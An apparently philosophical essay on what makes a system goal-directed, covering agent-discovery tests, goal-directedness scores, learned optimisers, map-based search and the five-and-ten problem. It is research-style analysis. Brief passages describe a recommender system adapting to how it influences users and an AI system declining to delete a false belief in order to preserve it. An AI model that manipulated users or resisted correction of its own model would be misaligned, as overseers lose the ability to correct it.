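Kenton and colleagues look for a system's reasons for acting. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

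Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

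The mouse should choose right. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should choose left. The mouse should also switch if that probability stays as it was but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a "mechanism", which specifies how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the probable location of the cheese. To find the arrows between mechanisms, an experimenter varies one mechanism and observes whether a second responds, while holding everything else fixed. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the chance of slipping and the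 cheese's probable location, so it receives an arrow from each.

Two more experiments show which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake:

- Cut the effects of a variable on whatever comes after it. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the graph comes after getting the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese's location survives.
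- Cut the effects of the mouse's choice. If the choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, which confirms that it was responding for the sake of those effects.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it behaves like the one from the cheese. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its decision rule. It is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow starts at its mechanism.

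The mouse must have a chance to learn about the changes. The experimenter can alter the ice in every trial, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and record its new rule. Changing the ice in only one later trial doesn't test adaptation, because the mouse would find out too late to adapt.

This requirement excludes some familiar examples of goal-directed systems. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because it no longer adapts after training.

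By the adaptation test, the seeker on the ring isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its motor runs backwards. If we include its builder, it qualifies, but so does a counter that someone built to move a token from cell 1 to cell 4. Neither machine responds to what its own moves achieve, so the test doesn't distinguish them, even though only the seeker responds to where the token is.

The test does better with the other cases. The lid doesn't adapt, but its designer would, which fits Filan's view of the lid. If a rich aunt paid Filan a large allowance only while he was ill, a healthy liver would lower his bank balance, but it would keep working the same way. The Go player would choose different moves if the rules changed and she learned the new ones. If she cared only about her team, she would hand over to Shin if she found out he was there. The cat would presumably wait somewhere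 else if it learned that mice had moved there.

A guard could still spoil the experiment, for example by replacing the mouse's brain whenever someone changes the ice. The experimenter gets the right answer if the graph includes the guard, because she then holds the guard fixed, but she may be misled if the graph leaves it out.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the correct decisions, utilities and agents, given five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally in every situation, so the proof doesn't cover a Go player who ought to give up her seat but doesn't know it. They also show that the procedure wrongly merges a person and a helpful robot into one agent if the two share a utility. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels that variable's immediate causes as utilities.

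The method can nevertheless correct mistakes. Some researchers had proposed rewarding content-recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that the systems would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from data about past users. If people then reacted differently to the content, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

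### Measuring the evidence for a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Whether a model of a mouse contains an agent therefore depends on whether we label some of its variables as mechanisms. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, doesn't use these labels and gives a score instead of a yes or no. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

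The goal alone doesn't determine a prediction, because the system may be good or bad at achieving it. So for every level of success the system could have, we find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. We then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour:

score = average of [log P(choice, on the best goal-based prediction) − log P(choice, on a random guess)]

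In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and a random guess gives each direction 0.5:

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, though one could give such scores a minus sign.

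On the ring, the score here covers only the first move, clockwise or anticlockwise, from the six cells where one route to cell 4 is shorter. The seeker always takes the shorter route and scores 1 bit. The counter takes it from cells 1, 2 and 3 but not from 5, 6 and 7, so it scores 0. If the token always starts on cell 1, both machines score 1 bit.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along the top, a goal in the top right corner and wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true goal, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2 (in natural units). When they used the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The scores for the true goal were probably so low because disastrous mistakes are less likely than minor ones under a goal-based prediction,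 while these policies made both equally often.

Another experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success is weaker evidence of aiming when many policies would succeed. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

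In the lid counterexample, the measure gives a score of zero if the lid can only stay where it is, because there are no choices to predict. If we add "leak" as an option that the lid never takes, it scores 1 bit for keeping the water in. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the choice of variables. At the extreme, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

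They also prove a theorem that helps with the liver case. If a system affects one thing only through another, its goal-directedness score for the intermediate thing is at least as high as its score for the final one. So if the liver affects Filan's bank balance only through his health, it scores at least as high for health as for money, though its score for money may still be above zero.

The Go player is a harder case. With Shin behind her, bad moves are the best way for her side to win, because they make him take over. She consistently chooses good moves, so the measure gives her a high score for avoiding a win. The measure compares her choices with their real consequences, which she is wrong about.

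Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the measure with a version of Scheffler's problem. In a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese scores zero, and so does every other possible mouse. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so its choices again make no difference to the outcome. A score of zero is reasonable if the measure is only of how much evidence the behaviour provides, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, but it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. We could get better evidence by putting some cheese in the grid.

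Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A model of one agent in an otherwise random environment can't represent this reasoning, and models capable of it quickly become too large to compute.

The score also depends on which situations actually arise. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying the measure under interventions as well, which would bring it closer to the adaptation test.

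The tests compare the system's actual behaviour with different alternatives, and this largely explains their verdicts:

| Test | Alternatives needed | Lid | Liver and money | Go player | Cat at an empty hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | The system absent or scrambled | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Robustness, as Flint defines it | Other starting states and pushes | Right | No verdict on the liver | No verdict on the player | Wrong unless we add mice |
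| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Actions with different effects, which the system can learn about | Right | Right | Right, but outside the proof | Right if the cat would follow the mice |
| Maximum entropy (MacDermott and colleagues) | Options not taken, in a range of situations | Depends on the options listed | No higher than for health | Wrong | No evidence |

### Unwilling, unable or distracted

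Everitt and colleagues separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower, using noisy measurements that it can repeat. The researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors but always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm and the simulated builder's average 17 cm, a model whose towers average 16 cm scores a half, because it is halfway between the two.

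Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of a full score on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The score depends on comparing each model with two agents that don't exist, one that acts at random and one that has the model's abilities and always does its best. A standby expert like Shin would distort this score too, because random play would cause him to step in.

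The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues come close to testing whether a system pursues something merely as a means. GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, but far less often when there was no door. So it picked up the key mostly to open the door, though apparently not only for that.

They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It made optimal moves 76.0% of the time, against 74.3% on matching grids without a key, but reached the goal 71.4% of the time, against 75.5%. Because both routes were optimal, comparing its moves with the best available ones could not have revealed that the key made it favour one route. To detect this, the researchers had to compare its routes with those it took when there was no key.

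## Are goals features of the agent's own model?

Several of these tests fail for the Go player because they depend on the real consequences of her moves, and she is wrong about what those consequences are. The agent-model account avoids this problem by placing her goal and her alternative moves in the model she uses to choose a move.

The 2023 essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes a planning AI that uses a model to predict the results of actions. A search procedure runs many actions through the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The search compares predictions, so it improves the world only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

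*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar idea to define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. The definition excludes Filan's lid because the lid's designer did the searching.

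### The options inside a planner

Suppose a new machine, the planner, moves the token. It reads the token's cell once and predicts where each of eight displacements would take the token: staying put, moving one to four cells clockwise, or moving one to three cells anticlockwise. It stores the eight predicted cells, compares each with a stored 4, and executes the displacement whose prediction matches. If the token starts in cell 1, the planner moves it three cells clockwise, through 2 and 3 to 4.

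The token moves just as it did with the seeker and the counter, but this run also includes eight predictions, each held in the machine's memory for a while. Although the token never goes to cell 6, the stored prediction "cell 6" is as real as the token. The agent-model account answers the puzzle about determinism by treating the options a planner compares as states of its own model. Those states are part of the one actual history, as are the comparison and the choice.

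Moruzzi's *Climbing the Ladder* makes reasoning about unrealised cases a condition of agency. In her example, Bob wants to lose weight and takes up basketball. He can't go back in time and not play, so he has to rely on a causal model to judge whether he would have lost the weight anyway.

Now suppose that the planner's map has its directions reversed, so that it predicts a lower cell number for clockwise moves and a higher one for anticlockwise moves. From cell 1, its predictions compare with the facts as follows:

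| Displacement from cell 1 | Predicted cell | Where it would really take the token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| 2 clockwise | 7 | 3 |
| 3 clockwise | 6 | 4 |
| 4 clockwise | 5 | 5 |
| 1 anticlockwise | 2 | 0 |
| 2 anticlockwise | 3 | 7 |
| 3 anticlockwise | 4 | 6 |

The planner picks three cells anticlockwise to reach cell 4, but the token arrives on cell 6. Starting from cells 0 to 7 in turn, the token ends on 4, 6, 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and 2. It ends on cell 4 only when it starts there or on the opposite cell, from which both routes are equally long. If we give each cell a utility of 4 minus its distance from cell 4, as before, the machine averages 2, the same as if we placed the token at random and left it there.

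On a robustness account, the machine has no tendency towards cell 4 here. Yet it compared every option with the number 4 and chose the one that matched. On the agent-model account, it was therefore aiming at cell 4 and missed, so its goal differed from its effects.

We judge people in the same way. A reply to Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a woman who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys paintings. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we inferred her goal from the effects of her actions, we would wrongly conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

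The reply suggests considering all the worlds in which she might have received such evidence. In most of them the button creates paintings, so pressing it makes sense for someone who likes paintings. But to say "most" we need to know how probable each world is. If we use the same probabilities for every agent, an agent that starts with different ones will look foolish. If we use the woman's own, we have to extract them from her somehow, which is the core problem according to the reply.

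Less extreme errors matter too. When two chess programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. According to the 2023 essay, each program steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions on which their estimates disagree. For the same reason, searching an imperfect model harder can lead to worse choices. If one plan in a thousand is useless but looks excellent because of a gap in the model, a search through ten plans will probably find none of these, but a search through 10,000 will almost certainly find at least one.

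The planner may even leave an error in place when it could correct it. Suppose training has given a system the false prediction that certain forbidden actions lead to disaster, and the system considers deleting this prediction. It has to evaluate the deletion with its present model, which predicts that the corrected system would take forbidden actions and that disaster would follow. The deletion therefore scores badly, and the system keeps the error. The essay offers this as a possibility and doesn't recommend it as a way of making AI safe.

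### Searching the map and searching the world

Some of what we call optimisation works without a map. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth imagines searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. We could compare the rocks on a balance one at a time, discarding any that are heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest of the others so far. Or we could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, apply the same procedure to the numbers, and then retrieve the winning rock from the pile. Wentworth calls the first a search in the territory and the second a search in the map.

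The map takes work to make, but we can make it before we know what it is for and then reuse it. If we have a list of 1,000 rocks in order of weight, a new reference weight requires only about ten comparisons instead of at least 1,000. The map also introduces new sources of error. The scale may drift, somebody may corrupt the spreadsheet, or we may pick up the wrong rock.

Wentworth compares this with an earlier distinction by Abram Demski between selection and control. Selectors produce candidates and compare them directly, as a route-finding program does with routes and evolution does with organisms. Controllers, such as thermostats, usually act on the world without an explicit set of candidates. The alternatives for a controller would be counterfactual worlds, and it isn't always clear which ones.

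Demski's distinction is useful for the puzzle about determinism because a selector's candidates all actually exist, whether as rocks, organisms or entries in a memory. Wentworth's distinction doesn't quite match Demski's. Evolution is a selector that works in the world without a map. Wentworth classes the search that uses a balance as control, but it looks like selection, since all the rocks are there to be compared. He prefers his own distinction because he thinks that an objectively defined space of options exists only in a model. Evolution, for instance, tries only a tiny part of the space of possible DNA sequences. That is a good reason to doubt that evolution searches the whole space, but selection among the organisms that actually lived doesn't require the rest of it.

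A reader correctly objected that a map is part of the territory, since a spreadsheet is a physical thing. The agent-model account depends on this. The planner's predictions belong to the actual history only because they are physical states.

A thermostat is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't search. Neither is the seeker, which checks the token's cell and moves one step. The account therefore doesn't distinguish the seeker from the counter, as we set out to do. Another of Wentworth's readers suggested that a thermostat does search a map, though one so abstract that it contains little more than two states. This would explain why the same thermostat could regulate a bath or the speed of a car, but it would also mean that a great many switches have maps.

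Hubinger and colleagues hold that most organisms, including plants, are not trying to achieve anything and just follow rules that evolution selected. Flint, by contrast, counts a tree as an optimising system in *The ground of optimization*.

Evolution doesn't seem to meet the requirement of an explicitly represented objective, if we take that requirement literally. It has no stored formula for fitness and makes no predictions. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* points out that outer processes of this sort select by what actually happened. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for training, since it selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes, but the human brains it produced search for other things and may decide against having children. They warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. Flint's square-root program is also a borderline case,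 because it can run on a formula for the slope and never calculate the objective.

Trained reflexes are the most awkward case for the definition. The 2023 essay describes how the Go program AlphaGo combines a neural network that suggests moves immediately with a search that finds stronger ones. Engineers can then train such a network to imitate the search results. We can do the same on the ring by giving a planner a correct map, running it once from each of the eight cells, recording its moves in a table, and discarding the planner. A machine that looks up its moves in the table will take the token to cell 4 from any cell, as the planner did, but the definition counts only the planner as an optimiser.

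One defence of this verdict is that the planner needs fewer edits than the table when the target or the motor changes. To make cell 5 the new target, we change one stored number in the planner but all eight entries in the table. If someone reverses the motor, we correct one rule in the planner's map but six entries in the table. Hubinger and colleagues care about search for a related reason. They expect it to produce coherent pursuit of an objective in unfamiliar situations, though they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The defence is reasonable, but it makes internal structure important because of what the machines would do under other conditions.

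Another reply is that much optimisation happens by trial and error. A commenter on the 2023 essay gives the example of a corporation that has no perfect model of tax law but gets better at avoiding tax over the years by trying things and learning from the results. Science works in a similar way. Even on the ring, if someone returns the token to cell 1 after each failure, a machine that never repeats a failed displacement will reach cell 4 within eight attempts without a map.

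Each of those attempts really happens, so trial and error needs neither a model nor an unrealised alternative. This makes the essay's title too strong. Its conclusion is more moderate, claiming that a system optimises the world strongly only if its model and the world correlate well. Trial and error is one way to improve that correlation, but it can't help a planner that gets only one attempt, which is the case where the alternatives were hardest to find.

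### What makes a stored number stand for cell 4?

The agent-model account relies on the planner's stored 4 referring to cell 4. Physically, the stored 4 is just a pattern of charges in memory, so the account needs an explanation of what makes it refer to that cell.

We can interpret the reversed-map planner's single run from cell 1 as a successful attempt to reach cell 6 with an accurate map, instead of an attempt to reach cell 4 with a wrong one. To do this, we let a stored n stand for cell 2 − n, adding 8 if the result is negative. A stored 1 still stands for cell 1, so the planner registered the token's position correctly. The stored goal, 4, now stands for cell 6. The predictions for clockwise moves, which were 0, 7, 6 and 5, now stand for cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, where those moves would really take the token. The other predictions are also correct under this code.

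Nothing that happened in the run rules out the new code. To reject it, we have to consider other starting positions. If the token were on cell 3, the planner's sensor would store a 3, which stands for cell 7 in the new code. Under the new code, the sensor would be wrong on every cell except 1 and 5, while under the ordinary code it would be right on every cell. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary code, but it depends on what the sensor would do on cells the token never occupied.

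An example from Hubinger and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Suppose a system learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, and they lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues would say that which goal the system has depends on the objective inside it. But if we find an internal signal that becomes active at red doors, we still have to ask whether it would become active at blue ones.

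One could instead use history to determine the meaning. An engineer who wrote the 4 into the planner's memory may have meant cell 4, and that is an actual event. This works for machines that people program by hand, but not for the maze, where the whole training history fits both interpretations.

We also need to explain why a stored cell counts as an option and not as, say, a memory of where the token used to be. The natural answer is that the planner would execute the corresponding displacement if that cell matched its goal best, which is another counterfactual. The agent-model account thus still relies on counterfactuals, but they now concern how a sensor or a comparison would respond, not whether the token would reach cell 4. This is enough to explain how a planner can have a goal that it would hardly ever reach.

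### "Could" as a label in a search

The planner's options also suggest what people mean when they say that they could do something. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starting from one of the simplest kinds of planning program. The program labels the initial state "reachable", then gives the same label to any state that some action would produce from a reachable state, until it labels the goal. If you know how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, you can label Berkeley reachable from San Jose without leaving home. The program has to treat its actions as reachable from the outset, or it would have nothing to search.

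Yudkowsky proposes that "I could do it" is how such a label feels to someone whose brain runs a search of this kind. It means that I would reach a certain state by taking a certain action, if I wanted to. Determinism doesn't make this false. In this sense, a man who is not at all suicidal could jump off a cliff, even though his brain will never select that action and it is therefore physically impossible that he will hit the ground. Yudkowsky warns against confusing this "could" with the one that indicates a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I liked.

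The computer scientist John McCarthy had reached a similar view. McCarthy (2000) argues that useful robots will need a kind of free will, and distinguishes having choices from being conscious of them. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) explains that the choosing mechanism is deterministic but uses a non-deterministic theory as a computational device.

Gary Drescher, also a computer scientist, defended the compatibility of choice and determinism in a 2009 talk, published as *Transcript: "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation"*. He imagines a computer-generated world whose program settles everything that happens in it. An agent in that world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, then moves towards the fruit. Drescher calls this computation a choice. He argues that denying that a choice took place because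 the outcome was settled in advance would also mean denying that a computer ever really adds up a list of numbers.

It also doesn't follow that the agent's reasoning was futile, since the agent avoided the cliff because it had worked out where the other move would lead. A reader adds that even "it couldn't have moved the other way" is too strong. The actual laws and past rule out that move, but they don't make it impossible in itself.

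McCarthy, Yudkowsky and Drescher show convincingly that a deterministic agent can deliberate, but they don't explain what makes a label correct. The planner with the reversed map labels cell 4 as reachable by going three cells anticlockwise, which is wrong because that displacement would take the token to cell 6. The label is in the machine's memory, but its accuracy depends on a counterfactual about the ring. For rings and roads, we can understand such counterfactuals as interventions.

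Options that nobody considers are a further difficulty. A guest at a funeral could start whistling, even if she never thinks of it and her brain never labels it. Saying that her brain would apply the label if someone asked her uses a counterfactual to explain "could".

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* instead equates "could" with being unable to know an algorithm's choice in advance, because no general method can work out what an arbitrary decision algorithm will choose without running it. But we may still be able to work out what a particular algorithm will do. For example, anyone can predict the correct planner's choice on the ring, yet the planner still compares eight options.

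### The five-and-ten problem

In Yudkowsky's account, an agent can't know which option it will choose until its search has finished. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into results, and pick the presses with the best results. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, so if she knows enough about the world and herself, she may be able to deduce it before her search has finished.

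Suppose that Emmy can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If she is certain that she will take the $5, she cannot work out what to expect from the $10 in the usual way:

P(gets $10, given that she takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) ÷ P(takes $10) = 0 ÷ 0

This has no value. An agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can do worse, because it may find a valid argument for taking the $5.

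*Embedded Agency* describes such an agent. It is a program that has access to its own source code and to the code of its universe, which simply pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

If the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes 10, it gets y.

If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none in the time available, it takes the 10. We would expect it to take the 10, since 10 is more than 5. But consider the following sentence, which we can call S:

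If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0.

In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof which the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent then takes the 5, because S gives 5 for the 5 and only 0 for the 10.
3. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of S is true.
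4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by following the source code through steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. So S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

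Everything the agent has proved is true. It does take the 5, and "if it takes 10, it gets 0" is true in the logician's sense because it doesn't take the 10. More thought won't help, since the proof is valid. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the argument in symbols and questions the step in which the agent proves that a proof of S would make it take the 5. The agent can prove this if its code guarantees it and the search runs long enough to find the proof. If the search stops too soon, the argument fails at the first step and the agent takes the 10 by default.

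The example also seems rigged, because the agent needs a proof to take the 5 but not to take the 10. *Embedded Agency* concedes this and considers a fairer agent, which looks for any proof of what the two actions lead to and then takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because it is very easy to prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10. But these straightforward proofs become longer if we replace the universe's program with an equivalent but more complicated one. The spurious proofs hardly grow, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

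*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* presents the view that the trouble comes from using the logician's "if" in place of a counterfactual one. This seems right, and the same substitution can also make an unchosen action look too good. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, studies agents that take an action only after proving that if they take it, the goal is achieved. Any proof that such an agent won't press a button is also a proof that if it presses the button, the goal is achieved.

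The five-and-ten problem therefore doesn't show that determinism makes choice impossible. But we still need the right way to interpret "if the agent acted differently". *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains that an agent that knows its source code and supposes that it acts differently has to consider a logically incoherent world, in which the same code gives a different output. The essay treats this as unsatisfactory and discusses other ways to think about the choice.

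### What an agent should hold fixed

Even an agent that knows its code should perhaps stay slightly uncertain about itself, since a cosmic ray could always damage its circuits. *Embedded Agency* argues that this uncertainty doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in the problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce bad counterfactuals. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. It might then go left for the poor reason that going right would mean it was insane, with all the bad consequences of that.

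Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the results from experience. This can work if it faces similar choices many times. But an action taken at random may have different results from the same action chosen deliberately. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that knows in advance when the agent will experiment, and that rewards experiments with the 5 and punishes experiments with the 10.

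*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent consider altered copies of itself. One copy is the same program except that it immediately takes the 5 at this decision, and another immediately takes the 10. The agent works out how each copy would do and imitates the more successful one. The copy that takes the 10 gets 10, and the agent can suppose that such a program exists without contradiction. This is an intervention, in Pearl's sense, on the agent's own output. It gives the right answer as long as the outcome depends only on what the agent does. If the outcome also depends on the agent's code, an altered copy may get a different result from the original even if both take the same action.

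In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz asks how we would design a robot. Its options can't be ordinary actions such as raising an arm, because a wall may be in the way. Schwarz instead gives the robot a set of basic commands, X1, X2 and so on, and a database of their usual effects: X2 normally raises the left arm, but presses it against the wall if one is in the way. The robot can learn these effects by trial and error early on. The database contains nothing about what causes the commands and doesn't identify them with any physical event. The robot should therefore be able to suppose that it chooses X2 without contradicting anything it knows about its own wiring.

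Schwarz leaves out the causes to stop the robot from reasoning backwards. Suppose Jack, who isn't rich, can go to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. He would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason for him to take it. We judge his options only by their consequences, ignoring what would have led him to choose them.

This is hard to reconcile with the theories of counterfactuals discussed earlier. Schwarz describes Jocasta, who believes that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Asked whether it does, she wants to tell the truth and says yes. On Lewis's view, if she had said no, a small miracle would have broken those laws, so "no" would have been true as well, and her belief gives her no reason to prefer "yes". On Dorr's view, the laws would have held and the past would have been different, but the same problem arises if we ask Jocasta about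 a past event that would have been different. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, outlines a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if she had chosen differently. Schwarz thinks we treat our options as interventions from outside the causal order. He regards this as a fiction, since real decisions have causes, but one we may be unable to do without.

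Drescher wants agents to take more into account. He defines a property that a state of the universe has if the laws lead from it to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the universe to have had this property a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand now. This doesn't change or cause the past, but he thinks his wish about the past is still a sensible reason to raise his hand. Schwarz's robot could not reason this way, because its commands have no connection with the past.

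The disagreement can cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. The agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open one that contains $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Drescher would take only the closed box. A robot that treats its choice as having no causes would regard the contents as fixed and take both. Drescher admits that a fully convincing case would require a theory of what would be so if one acted differently, and that he has only tested intuitions about what such a theory should imply. The two agents could have the same goal and the same information about the boxes and still choose differently, because they hold different facts fixed when they suppose that they act otherwise.

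## Do goals belong to the observer's description?

An observer can use a goal to predict what a machine will do, even if the machine has no model of its own. Someone who has watched the seeker may think "it wants the token on cell 4" and work out its next move from that. On the observer-relative account, the goal belongs to the observer's description. So do the alternatives, because she has to consider several moves to find the one that would serve the goal.

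### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

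This last strategy works for people almost all the time, and also for chess computers and, in a small way, for clams and thermostats. Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way across a great many cases. He recognises that this definition may include too many things. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance, since we already knew that it would stay put and made up its beliefs to match.

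But that reply seems to make goals depend on how little the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict every particle in a human body and would not need to talk about beliefs. The Martians are in the position of Baker's observer, to whom nothing is an optimiser. Their case raises the question of whether we have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as ourselves.

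Dennett answers by imagining Martians who foresee the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by other brokers, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed something objective.

The answer is good, but it uses a counterfactual. The other finger movements did not happen, so a complete record of the actual future leaves them out. The Martians could still discover them, because they know the laws and can calculate what would follow from a different start. They have all the information they need, but they have never asked which differences would have mattered.

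In a second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many details, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To someone who knew nothing of goals, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett's explanation is that some patterns in human affairs absorb physical disturbances, though not always. The husband, for example, would have coped with different traffic. The goal-based prediction therefore succeeds because he has the kind of robustness that Flint describes, which does not depend on who is observing him.

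For Dennett, then, we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

### What makes a pattern real?

A decade later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gave a more exact test. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots come in alternating groups of ten black and ten white, with a few exceptions, we can send that rule and a list of the exceptions in far fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Adding enough random noise destroys the pattern, because the list of exceptions grows until the rule no longer saves any bits.

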